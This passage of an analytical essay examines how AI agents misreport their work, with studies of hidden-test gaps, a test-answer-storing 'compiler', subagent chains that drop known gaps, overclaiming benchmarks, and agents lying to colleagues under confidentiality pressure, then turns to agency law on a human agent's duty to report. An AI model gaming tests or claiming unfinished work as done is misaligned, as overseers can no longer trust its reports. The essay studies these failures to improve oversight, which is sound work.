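where *s*ᵥ is the share of visible tests that the program passes and *s*ₕ the share of hidden tests.

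Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised repeated attempts. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The largest gap among tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code was 21 points, while some programs for tasks of over 25,000 lines passed the visible tests and failed every hidden one. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, however. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close it.

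Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent plainly cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. But an agent may also build features that work alone and fail together because it isn't good enough at designing large programs. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits cheating. In both cases, the principal gets a true report that all tests pass, but the software is broken.

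Agents can also tamper with the code or the tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search its records of agent tests for cheating and had people confirm each successful case. Among 498 software repairs, it found five in which OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests without a real fix. In one, the model switched off a built-in check instead of correcting the bug that made the check fail. Several models also edited the tests, but this had no effect because the scoring system restored the originals before running them. CAISI published these results in late 2025 and warned that its search could have missed cases.

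A software team can take the same precaution by running its own clean copy of the tests. It can also keep some tests hidden, as long as they cover only what the instruction asked for. The hidden tests lose their value if the team keeps telling the agent which ones failed, because the agent can then work towards them as it did with the visible ones.

### Choosing what to check

A team can run simple automatic checks on every report, such as counting opened files, rerunning tests and querying a database, but it has less time for human review. One common idea is to ask the agent how confident it is and send only its least confident work to a person.

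*Does confidence gating work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined 2,004 decisions by two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' stated confidence helped identify which structured questions they had answered wrongly, but it was of little use for choosing which software repairs to review.

Models don't consistently act on the confidence they state. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), models often bet against their own confident predictions. They also frequently failed to use a tool that guaranteed the right answer, even when they reported near-zero confidence in their own. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that agents systematically overstated their confidence when it determined which agent's work the system would use. A model could also learn to report high confidence in training if low confidence leads to reviews and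 reviews lead to lower scores.

A second model may give a better signal than an agent's own stated confidence. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) had one model estimate how much a user's request raised the likelihood of another agent's tool call. In one set of tests, this estimate predicted whether the call was correct with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79, which was 0.07 to 0.28 higher than the agents' stated confidence. The advantage was largest for agents whose stated confidence barely predicted correctness. In another set of tests, a similar method did only as well as agents that assessed themselves well.

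Stated confidence can still help if the team uses it only to sort the work into groups and then checks a random sample from each. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to an academic test, of which 80.5% were correct. With 200 human checks divided among the groups in proportion to their size, the estimate of accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points. Checking the same number from every group gave an error of 4.6 points, because many checks went to small groups. Ignoring confidence and choosing 200 answers at random would give an error of about 2.8 points, so the grouping helps only slightly. But misleading confidence scores can't bias the estimate, because people check a random sample at every level of confidence.

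Estimating how often an agent is wrong is different from finding its errors. Suppose a company receives 1,000 claims of success, of which 70 are false. Checking 100 at random would find about seven false claims. If the word counter performed as it did in Advani's tests, checking the 100 most suspicious would find about 50. The company would miss the other 20 unless it also checked some of the 900 unflagged claims at random. Random checks would also show when the word counter had become less accurate, and they would leave no type of claim that the agent could falsify without risking a check.

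The cost of an error matters as much as its probability. If a claim has a 2% chance of being false and the error would cost $10,000, the expected loss is $200. If another claim has a 30% chance of being false and the error would cost $100, the expected loss is $30. If both take ten minutes to check, the team should start with the first claim, even though it is more likely to be true.

The team should also be careful about letting the agent choose what to verify. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which agents could make only a limited number of checks on stored information. They mostly checked items that supported their existing plan. They were far less likely to check stored notes that stated a constraint affecting the decision, even though an outdated constraint could lead them to the wrong choice.

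Passing a spot check may say little about the rest of a report. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how little. If *f* of a report's *n* claims are false and someone checks *b* claims at random, the probability of missing every false one is

*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*)

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *n*. Let *p* be the probability, before any checks, that the whole report is true. If the report passes, this rises to

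*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

Suppose the agent writes a separate verdict on each of the 40 files, and the team tests a verdict by rereading the file. The team thinks there is a 50% chance that every verdict is right. The table shows what the team learns from these tests if the other possibility is that one, two or nine verdicts are wrong.

| Wrong verdicts in a bad report | Chance that five checks miss them all | Chance that the report is fully correct after passing five checks | Checks needed to reach 90% |
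|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 26% | 79% | 8 |
| 2 | 76% | 57% | 27 |
| 1 | 88% | 53% | 36 |

Spot checks are therefore good at exposing an agent that makes many errors but can easily miss a single serious one. The calculation assumes that the checker makes no mistakes and that errors are equally likely to be anywhere. If the team knows that agents tend to skip long files or awkward folders, it can improve its chance of finding errors by checking those first.

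Extra true claims also make false ones harder to find. If two claims in a report are false, checking five claims at random will catch at least one false claim 78% of the time in a report of ten claims, but only 12% of the time in a report of 80. Bańka and Chudziak recommend either checking more claims as reports get longer or limiting their length. A team that can make only five checks could ask the agent for a shorter report, with the list of unopened files at the top.

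## Reports in chains of agents and under several principals

An agent with a large task often hands parts of it to other agents, called *subagents*, and combines their reports into one. It must still report to the user, but it is now also a principal and must decide how much of its subagents' reports to believe.

Suppose the agent reviewing the 40 files gives ten to each of four subagents. Three of them read all ten. The fourth opens one and writes, "Reviewed my files, no defects found." The lead agent typically receives only this message, while the fourth subagent's tool calls stay in a separate record. The lead agent then tells the team that all 40 files were reviewed, and the team ships nine unexamined files. Nothing in the lead agent's own trace contradicts its claim, because the false statement came from the subagent.

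Instructions can also change as they pass from one agent to the next. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy of 20 failures between agents, uses the term *scope distortion* for a delegation that omits, changes or broadens a constraint from the agent above. If the team wants every file read in full but the lead agent only tells its subagents to look for defects, a subagent can search for a few suspicious words and truthfully report that it has finished. The taxonomy also covers agents that fail to notice a contradiction even though they have every premise of it on record. For example, a lead agent could receive four lists naming a total of 31 opened files and still report that all 40 were opened.

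Some systems are designed for the possibility that subagents' reports are wrong. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes agents that convert programs from one programming language to another. After each attempt, a worker agent reports its status as "done", "blocked", "more work", "infeasible" or "error", so it has several standard ways to report that it hasn't finished. A separate check then tests whether the work meets the objective, whatever the worker reported.

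### How a known gap gets lost

Now suppose the fourth subagent admits that it left nine files unopened. This news has to survive the subagent's own report, the lead agent's summary and the summary of a third agent that prepares the whole release. If each of the three layers passes on a known gap with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the user hears of it with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

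or about 51% of the time. With five layers, this falls to 33%. For the user to hear of 90% of gaps through three layers, each layer would have to pass on about 96.5% of them.

The layers may not be independent, because some gaps look more important than others. Suppose every layer always passes on the more striking half of the gaps, and each of the rest with probability 0.6. The average is still 0.8, but the user hears of 61% of gaps overall and only 22% of the less striking ones. Layers that run on the same model seem especially likely to overlook the same things.

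An agent's wording also affects what the next agent passes on. One agent might rewrite "Nine of my ten files unopened" as "limited coverage in one folder", which the next agent is more likely to drop. But an agent that compares the opened files with the full list can find a gap that no agent below it reported.

### File reviews with subagents

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* includes a controlled experiment on delegation, with 1,200 runs of the OverclaimBench file reviews by six Claude and GPT models. In half of the runs, the agent had instructions to use subagents for substantial parts of the work and to combine the findings itself. In the other half, it had instructions to do everything alone.

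| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that claimed to be complete | 207 | 98 |
| Incomplete reviews that did not mention the gap | 69 | 85 |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

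Delegation clearly improved the work. Far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the share of all runs that ended in a misleading report fell from 46% to about 31%. But among incomplete reviews, the share with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. With delegation, this share ranged from 83% to 100% across the six models. The lowest figure is for Claude Opus 5, which misled the user in five of its six incomplete reviews. The increase was clear for the Claude models. The GPT models had little room to get worse, because they already misled the user in more than 90% of their incomplete reviews when they worked alone.

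One possible reason is that the remaining gaps were smaller, and a small gap is easier to overlook. The averages imply that an incomplete review missed about 23% of the files without subagents and 8% with them. However, the size of the gap made little difference to false claims in the benchmark's main tests.

The lead agent may also not have known about the gap. The experiment compares the final report with everything the lead agent and its subagents read, so it can't show whether a subagent hid the gap or the lead agent left it out of the final report. Researchers could find out by comparing each subagent's message with that subagent's trace, and then with the report.

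There is some evidence that lead agents don't check what their subagents report. Before publishing its system card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft with the company's internal records. The resulting review pointed out that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. According to internal reports and preliminary measurements, Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The published review gives no rate for this. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it plans to analyse multi-agent settings.

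### Faults that no agent looks for

The chain calculation assumes that at least one agent knows about a gap, but in a team, each agent may leave it to the others to look for one. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

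With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and at most about 5 for two less capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's results on one task are therefore a poor guide to how a team of its agents will do on another.

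Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to do less when others could act instead. They had a language model read and label the transcripts. In the sepsis task with Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm if they noticed it. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference in safety scores, but for much less of the difference in the recommender task. The labelling model also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

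Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. In the sepsis task, requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager did not close the gap either. Such a requirement has little effect if no agent runs the test that would reveal a problem.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager appointed one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and with authority to change any file, and wrote a document setting out the system's safety requirements. Having a safety lead restored testing and repair to roughly the level of a single agent. The document had little effect on testing or repair, but seemed to make the agents more cautious. A similar combination worked best when teams running Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals.

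The experiments covered only Claude models and measured the safety of the work, not the honesty of reports about it. A similar setup for reporting would make one agent responsible for the final report, give it access to every subagent's trace, and let it send work back. Its effect on misreporting is untested.

### Who answers for a subagent's work

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) that economists' tools apply to teams of AI agents. The supervising agent is the principal, and its subagents have information that it lacks. Each subagent receives different material, its written reasoning may stay hidden, and its behavior is hard to predict from the model's parameters. This creates *adverse selection*, where the supervisor can't tell beforehand what kind of agent it is dealing with, and *moral hazard*, where it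 can't see what the agent does after receiving the task. Economists' remedies include screening agents before delegating, monitoring them, and rewarding them for results.

The argument also assumes that subagents have goals that conflict with the supervisor's. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models deceived people or acted against them, including some experiments that involved a threat to replace the model. This is weak evidence about how an ordinary subagent would behave when asked to read ten files. But teams can fail even without conflicting goals, as the teams studied by Srinivasan and colleagues did worse although all their agents were working towards the same goals.

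The theory's account of hidden information therefore applies more reliably than its account of incentives. The developer has to supply rewards and penalties during training, but a supervising agent can choose its subagents carefully, check their work and do what they missed.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should remain accountable for everything it subcontracts. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates part of the task to C, B must check C's work and send A a signed statement about it. A then checks B's own work and whether B checked C's properly. If C's failure causes a loss, A recovers it from B, and B can seek compensation from C. Long chains would also have *liability firebreaks*, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

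In the 40-file review, the lead agent could not excuse its false report by pointing to the fourth subagent's message. This gives the lead agent's developer a reason to make it check such messages, and the team has to deal with only one agent. But a signed statement can be false. The sample statement in the proposal lists a completed subtask, a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used, but has no field for unfinished work. An AI agent also has no money of its own, so a person or company would have to cover any loss.

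Tomašev and colleagues note that B may also want to keep its supplier, C, confidential from its client, A. B then has a commercial reason to leave out facts that A needs to judge the work.

### Principals who disagree about disclosure

Even a single agent can have several principals. The developer trains the model and sets general rules, a company deploys it in a product and adds its own instructions, and a user gives it a task. These principals may want different things disclosed. For example, the developer might want records of every failure so it can improve the model, while the company wants its customers' data kept private.

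Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI agent for a refund. The shop's fraud check blocks the payment, and the shop has told the agent not to discuss fraud checks. The customer then asks what happened.

| Reply | Type of reply | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| "Our fraud check blocked the refund." | Disclosure | Knows the outcome and the reason |
| "I couldn't issue the refund, and I can't share the reason. You can ask a staff member to review it." | Open refusal | Knows the outcome and that the agent is withholding something |
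| "I've recorded your request." | Omission | Probably expects the money |
| "Refunds usually take up to ten days." | Misdirection with a true statement | Probably expects the money |
| "The payment system is down." | False statement | Believes in a fault that doesn't exist |

The open refusal keeps the shop's secret without misreporting anything. The customer learns less than they would like, but knows that the task failed and what to do next. The last three replies also keep the secret, but they mislead the customer. The shop may have good reasons to hide how it detects fraud, but it doesn't need the customer to believe that a refund is coming. A reasonable rule would let a company limit the reasons an agent gives, but not let it stop the agent from admitting that the task is unfinished.

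A refusal to explain can still reveal the secret. If the agent explains every failed refund except those stopped by fraud checks, customers will learn that a refusal to explain means a fraud check. The shop can avoid this by having the agent give the same refusal for every blocked refund, but the agent will then tell honest customers less.

### Honesty, confidentiality and completion

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, tested what agents do when a secret, a direct question and a task are in conflict. In a simulated company, four employees let their personal AI agents decide who will work on what. Alice and Carol are data scientists, and one of them has to work with Bob. Private messages show that both want to avoid him because of his repeated harassment and sexist comments. Both are better prepared for the task with Bob than for the alternative, so they can't honestly cite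 their skills as a reason to avoid it.

The instructions forbid each agent to reveal or hint at anything its employee has said in private, but another agent keeps asking anyone who turns down a task for "the actual obstacle". Alice's agent can give a misleading reason, reveal the real one, refuse to explain, or accept the task with Bob after all. Refusing to explain is honest and keeps the secret, but nobody gets an assignment unless Carol's agent gives in.

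The main analysis covers ten runs of each of seven open-weight models, with two agents per run in Alice's or Carol's position. Of these 140 agents, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Of those, 41 made false claims, and another 66 misled their colleagues by presenting a true consideration as if it were the real reason. The remaining 28 did not deceive anyone, mostly because they declined to explain. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with a valid assignment of tasks.

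Taraz and colleagues also varied how strongly the instructions demanded confidentiality. The table gives shares of all 140 agents at each level. An agent that disclosed the real reason also appears in one of the other columns if it tried to avoid Bob.

| Confidentiality instruction | Disclosed the real reason | Made a false claim | Only misdirected | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
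| Medium | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strong | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

More than half of the agents deceived their colleagues even without an instruction to keep secrets. Deception became more common when a confidentiality instruction was added. Strengthening that instruction almost eliminated disclosure without increasing deception further, so better secrecy does not always mean less honesty.

Adding the instruction "never lie on Alice's behalf" to the strong version had little effect, and about 30 of 100 agents still made false claims. The number that did so without acknowledging the falsehood in their reasoning rose from 9 to 16. The difference is small, but the instruction may have led agents to stop examining their claims rather than make them more honest. Agents that did notice a false claim usually found reasons to dismiss the objection. One posted a false claim, considered correcting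 it, left it in place because it was useful, and admitted this only to Alice, its principal.

Among commercial models, 4 of 20 agents running Claude Opus 5 and 2 of 20 running GPT-5.6-sol made false claims. GPT-5.6-sol did much worse in a variant that offered a ready-made excuse, in which a colleague asked Alice for help at 4 pm, the only time Bob was free to meet. In 8 of 10 runs, the agent presented this appointment as fixed and used it to avoid Bob. When Alice had no reason to avoid him, agents usually suggested moving the appointment.

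All of these results come from one scenario, in which the agents made false statements to colleagues, not to the employees they worked for. The results show that a conflict over disclosure can lead an agent to deceive without anyone asking it to, but they don't show how often an agent will mislead its own principal. In ordinary use, the most obvious solution would be for the agent to stop and ask Alice what she wanted it to say. The experiment ruled this out because the employees had told their agents that they were unavailable and not to wait for approval.

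## What agency law requires of a human agent's report

Suppose the software team hires a freelance reviewer instead of using an AI agent. She agrees to read the 40 files for $100 each, follow the team's instructions and answer a customer's questions about the review on the team's behalf. She opens 31 files, writes "I reviewed all 40 files and found two defects", and collects the full $4,000. In the economic models, only the team's payments and checks would give her a reason to report accurately. The common law, which judges develop case by case, adds duties that apply even if her contract has no terms about reporting.

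### Whether the reviewer is a legal agent

Under section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent is someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. The other person must also show that they agree to this. The Restatement is not a statute, but American courts rely on it heavily. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led its drafting, writes in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that an agent's duties vary little between states.

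Control means the team can give the reviewer new instructions halfway through the job. The team can also end her authority at any time, even if that breaks the contract. The parties usually need no written agreement, and what they call the relationship does not determine whether she is legally an agent. If the agreement has her acting for the team and under its control, a clause saying she owes no agent's duties will not remove them.

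Her dealings with the customer help determine whether she is a legal agent, because an agent normally represents the principal to other people. A freelancer who only read files and sent an opinion might be an ordinary contractor. An employee who did the same work would be an agent, since the common-law definition includes employees.

### The duty to inform

Under §8.11, as DeMott describes it, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows and that are material to the agent's duties, including facts about what the agent did or failed to do. A similar rule in §381 of the previous Restatement covered relevant information that the agent had notice "the principal would desire to have" (quoted in DeMott, 2003, *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*).

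The reviewer therefore breaches her duty by hiding the nine unopened files, and would breach it even if she had written only "I found two defects". She must tell the team about the unopened files even if no one asks whether she finished. The law is stricter here than the belief-based definition of an honesty bug in AI systems, which excludes omissions.

The duty applies to senior executives too. In a 2016 case about Yahoo, a Delaware court held that the chief executive may have breached it by not telling the board about changes to her deputy's pay package. The duty dates back to at least 1843, when a Pennsylvania court held, in a judgment published by Counsel Stack, that an agent had to keep his principal informed of his actions and compensate him for any loss caused by failing to do so.

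The agent's duty to disclose has two main limits. The principal can say that it doesn't want certain information, although company directors aren't entirely free to do this to avoid hearing what senior managers know. The agent also needn't disclose information if doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else. For example, if the reviewer learned in confidence from another client that a software component was faulty, she might have to keep that from the team.

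Neither limit helps her with the nine files. An agent can end the relationship at any time, so she was free to stop after 31, but she had to tell the team. DeMott argues that an agent who deliberately abandons the work without notice also breaches the duty of loyalty.

### Care, loyalty and records

Section 8.08 requires an agent to act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. An agent who claims special expertise must meet the standard of agents who have it. The reviewer could breach this duty without lying, for example by guessing how many files she had read when she could have checked her notes. The contract can raise or lower the standard.

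Loyalty is a *fiduciary* duty, so the agent must put the principal's interests first in everything connected with the job. If the reviewer takes a supplier's money to overlook defects in its component, she breaches this duty even if the team loses nothing.

A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but under §8.06 the agent must first disclose all the material facts, unless the principal already knows them or doesn't want to know them. Suppose the reviewer tells the team that she has "some past connection" with the supplier, when the supplier is currently paying her. If the team agrees to let her continue, that agreement would not excuse the payment. A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, but only if it knows the material facts, so approval based on a false report isn't valid.

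The duty to keep records in §8.12 is narrow. As DeMott describes it, the agent must keep the principal's property separate and account for money and other property received or paid out. If the team gives the reviewer $500 for a testing service, she has to show where it went. This duty doesn't require a log of the files she read, but she might still need to keep one because the contract requires it, the team told her to, or competent reviewers normally do.

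When an agent's accounts are missing, courts can put the burden of proof on the agent. In one Arkansas case, a man ran a shop that took in about $398,000 between 1947 and 1953. The state's Supreme Court held that he had to keep accurate records and account to the owner, which he had "completely failed to do". The Circuit Court of the District of Columbia went further in *Yates et al. v. Arden et al* (1838). It said that if an agent mixes the principal's goods with his own and can't tell them apart, all of them count as the principal's.

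These rules remove the advantage of keeping poor records. They concern money and goods, however, so a reviewer's missing log would make her claim to have read a file harder to believe, but a court wouldn't automatically treat the file as unread.

### Admitting one's own wrongdoing

The American duty to inform extends to the agent's own conduct. English courts have been more reluctant to make people report themselves, and whether they do depends on who the person is.

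In *Bell v Lever Brothers* (1932), Lever paid Bell £30,000 to leave his post as chairman of Niger, one of its subsidiaries. It then discovered that he had made secret profits at Niger's expense, for which it could have dismissed him without compensation. The jury found that Lever wouldn't have paid had it known, but that Bell had not committed fraud. The House of Lords held that Bell had no duty to disclose his misconduct to Lever, so Lever couldn't recover the money. Lord Atkin stressed that Bell was a director of Niger, not of Lever. Lord Thankerton said more broadly that neither an employee nor a director had to volunteer such breaches, except in cases of fraud.

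In *Item Software v Fassihi* (2004), Fassihi was Item's sales director while the company was renegotiating an important contract. According to *Directorial Disclosure* (2005), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, he encouraged the company to raise its price while secretly trying to win the contract for himself. Neither won the contract. The Court of Appeal held that he should have told the board what he was doing. It relied on a director's general duty to act in what he believes in good faith to be the company's best interests, and did not create a separate duty to confess.

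The judges in *Fassihi* left open how far employees must disclose their own misconduct, and the Court of Appeal answered that question in *Ranson v Customer Systems PLC* (2012). Ranson was a divisional manager responsible for 59% of his employer's revenue, but he wasn't a director and was still on the contract he signed as a new graduate. Before leaving to start a rival business, he discussed work with two of his employer's contacts and didn't report it. The court held that an employee must disclose his own wrongdoing only if his contract requires it, and Ranson's did not.

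| Person | Duty to disclose their own wrongdoing |
|---|---|
| Employee in England | Only if the employment contract requires it |
| Company director in England | When good faith towards the company requires it |
| Legal agent in the United States | When the facts are material to the agent's duties, subject to the limits on the duty to inform |

The boundary between the first two rows has not always been clear. XpertHR's *Contracts of employment* reports that in *Tesco v Pook*, an earlier case about fraudulent invoices, the High Court extended the duty to senior employees as well as directors. Under *Ranson*, a later decision of a higher court, an employee's duty depends on the contract. A contract can require employees to disclose their own misconduct without saying so explicitly. In one case that the Court of Appeal discussed, a manager had agreed to disclose all the group's affairs he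 knew of, and this covered his own attempts to take away its staff and customers.

*Bell* and *Ranson* protect silence about past misconduct, but not false reports. If the reviewer worked in England, she couldn't rely on them to justify writing "all 40 files". If she had written only "I found two defects", more would depend on her contract, so the team should require her to list every file she didn't open.

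### What a false report can cost the reviewer

The most familiar remedy is damages for loss that the breach caused. Suppose a defect in one of the nine files costs the team $10,000 after the release. The reviewer may owe the team that amount if an honest report would have led an engineer to find the defect. If the engineer would have missed it anyway, the reviewer's report didn't cause the loss. She can reduce what she owes by admitting the gap before the release, when the team can still send someone to read the files. Unlike confession training, the law doesn't otherwise reward the admission.

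A disloyal agent may also have to surrender any profit from the breach, such as the supplier's bribe, even if the principal has lost nothing. An American court can also order the agent to give up pay earned while disloyal. DeMott notes that this may be the only practical remedy when the agent made no profit and the principal can't prove a loss. Forfeiting pay can also give the principal a windfall, because the principal keeps the benefit of work it no longer has to pay for. Recent decisions leave the remedy to the judge's discretion.

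How much pay a disloyal agent forfeits can depend on how she is paid. In one case, an investment bank's adviser had acted disloyally in three of his last four deals. The bank didn't pay him by the deal, so the court based the forfeiture on the whole period of disloyalty. English courts may be more lenient about pay. According to Humphreys' *Director betrayed loyalty to his company*, Fassihi was entitled to his salary up to the day of his dismissal.

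The honesty condition from principal-agent theory shows why the size of the penalty matters. The reviewer earns $3,100 if she admits that she read 31 files. If she makes a false claim and nobody catches it, she earns $4,000, which is $900 more.

| Result if the team catches the false claim | Share of false claims the team must catch to make honesty pay |
|---|---|
| She repays $900 for the unread files | 100% |
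| She loses the whole $4,000 fee | 22.5% |
| She loses the fee and pays $10,000 in damages | 6.4% |

If she has to repay only the $900, she is no worse off than if she had been honest, so she might as well try. These figures assume that the team always pursues a false claim it discovers, but principals seldom sue their agents. DeMott suggests that some agents stayed silent because they reasonably believed the principal didn't want to know. Employers may also worry that suing staff over honest mistakes would hurt morale. An agent may care more about being paid today than about a possible lawsuit later. The reviewer also risks losing future work, which could matter more to her than the fee.

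### Innocent, negligent and fraudulent misstatements

Suppose the customer asks the reviewer whether anyone has checked all the code, and she answers yes on the team's behalf. The legal consequences depend on what she knew and how careful she was.

| Type of statement | Example | Her liability to the team | The team's liability to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | A reliable counting tool failed in a way she couldn't have noticed | Probably none, if she took proper care | The customer may still be able to claim damages or cancel the deal |
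| Negligent | She guessed without checking her notes | Damages for any loss she caused | The customer may be able to claim damages or cancel the deal |
| Fraudulent | She knew that nine files remained | Damages, and possibly loss of her fee | Liability for fraud, with punitive damages possible |

The last column follows DeMott's example of an agent who sells a collector's painting as a Vermeer when it is a forgery. If the agent knows it is a forgery, the buyer can sue both the agent and the collector for fraud, even though the collector believed the painting was genuine. If the agent was careless or simply mistaken, the buyer may still have a claim against the collector. The collector can't avoid liability by showing that she authorised only true statements.

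In the table, the reviewer owes the team nothing for an innocent mistake, but the team may still have to compensate the customer. A principal can therefore be liable for a false statement that neither the principal nor the agent could have avoided. The customer relied on the statement and had even less opportunity to check it.

### What the law treats the principal as knowing

The collector is liable for fraud because the law treats her as knowing what her agent knew, a rule called *imputation*. Under §5.03, the rule generally covers facts that the agent knows or has reason to know and that are material to the agent's duties, even if the agent never reported them.

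In DeMott's other main example, a collector buys land for a museum. Her agent discovers that someone else has an unrecorded claim on the land, but doesn't tell her because he fears losing his commission. The other person can then enforce the claim as if the collector had known about it when she bought the land.

An agent has "reason to know" something if she could reasonably infer it from what she has seen. If an estate agent sees piles of sawdust around a house and avoids looking further, a court may treat the seller as having reason to know about termites. The rule doesn't cover everything an agent would have discovered by doing her job. If our reviewer notices a third defect and keeps quiet, the law can impute that knowledge to the team, but not knowledge of defects in the nine files she never opened. The team could still be liable for those defects if it owed the customer a proper review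 and relied on her to carry it out.

When deciding whether to impute an agent's knowledge to her principal, American courts mostly disregard where she learned it, unless she had to keep it confidential. English courts have given this more weight. In an 1884 case, a company secretary heard at a family gathering that someone had a claim on some of the company's shares. The court refused to impute this knowledge to the company because he hadn't been there on its business. The law also doesn't impute facts that the agent has forgotten, though some courts presume that an agent remembers what she learned recently.

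Imputation protects outsiders, and an agent can't rely on it against the principal. In one American case, a father hired an agent to find a horse for his son. The agent hid important facts about a horse called Vorst, including that he was also working for its owner. When the horse proved untrainable and the father sued, the agent argued that the father legally knew everything his agent knew. The court rejected this argument, which would have let an agent use his own concealment as a defence.

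Imputation holds a principal responsible for facts that an agent knew but didn't report. Mechem (1908), in *Notice to, or Knowledge of, an Agent*, quotes the traditional justification, that otherwise people could profit from what their agents know while keeping themselves ignorant. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, similarly argues that people who act through agents shouldn't thereby escape the consequences of their choices. Imputation also spares an outsider from having to prove that the principal quietly encouraged the agent's silence, which DeMott says would rarely be possible.

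I find DeMott's reason the most persuasive, because it concerns something the principal can change.

A principal who pays only for finished deals gives an agent a reason to hide bad news, and imputation makes the principal bear some of the consequences. The team did something similar when it paid by the file without asking for evidence. Because ignorance is no defence, a principal has good reason to choose agents carefully, supervise them and make bad news easy to report.

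The main exception, in §5.04, applies when the agent has acted against the principal's interests. DeMott explains that mixed motives are not enough. The land agent who kept quiet to protect his commission was still getting the collector the land she wanted, so the law imputes his knowledge to her. If the seller had bribed him to keep quiet, the law normally would not impute it, because his silence would have resulted from the bribe rather than from her arrangement with him.

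Even then, American courts may impute the agent's knowledge to the principal to protect an outsider who reasonably trusted the agent. They may also do so when the principal learns what happened and keeps the benefit. If a supplier bribed the reviewer to hide a defect, the team could probably deny knowing about it in a dispute with that supplier. That denial would be much weaker against a customer who had trusted the reviewer in good faith.

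Legislators can also change the rule. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Imputed knowledge and notice*, part of the state's law on real estate brokers, a client isn't treated as knowing facts that only the broker knows, unless they agree otherwise in writing. This protects clients from being held to knowledge they didn't have, but it gives them less reason to find out what their brokers know.

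### What the rules presuppose about the agent

Damages deter the reviewer only if she has money or insurance. If she has neither, the team's best protection may be to withhold part of her fee until it has checked her work. The threat of losing future clients deters her only if she wants more work and those clients can find out what she did.

These duties assume that the agent understands a good deal. To know what to report, she has to recognise which facts matter to the team and what it would want to know. Negligence requires a standard of care that she could have met, and fraud requires that she knew her statement was false. Agency also depends on her consent.

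Finally, the team needs someone it can sue. Under §3.05, almost any person can have the power to act for a principal, but the agent's own legal capacity determines the extent of her own duties and liabilities. A teenager, for example, may be able to bind an employer to a contract that she lacks the capacity to make for herself. The employer might then have little recourse against her, and the problem is harder still when the one doing the work is not a person.

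## Agency law when the agent is not a legal person

Suppose the team replaces its freelance reviewer with an AI agent, which also opens only 31 of the 40 files and claims to have reviewed them all. The team can't sue the AI agent, and agency law imposes no duties on it. If the team wants compensation, it has to find a person or company that is legally responsible for the report.

### Why an AI agent owes no duty to report

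The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Only a person can be a legal agent.
2. A computer program is not a person in law.
3. An AI agent is a computer program, so it is not a legal agent.
4. Only a person can owe a legal duty, so an AI agent has no duty to report truthfully, under agency law or any other law.

A *person* here means anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties, including companies and governments. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, considers a possible exception in maritime law, where people can sue a ship itself. She regards the ship as a legal fiction because it doesn't choose the lawyer who defends it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts that nearly every US state has adopted, calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent", but excludes such programs from its definition of a person.

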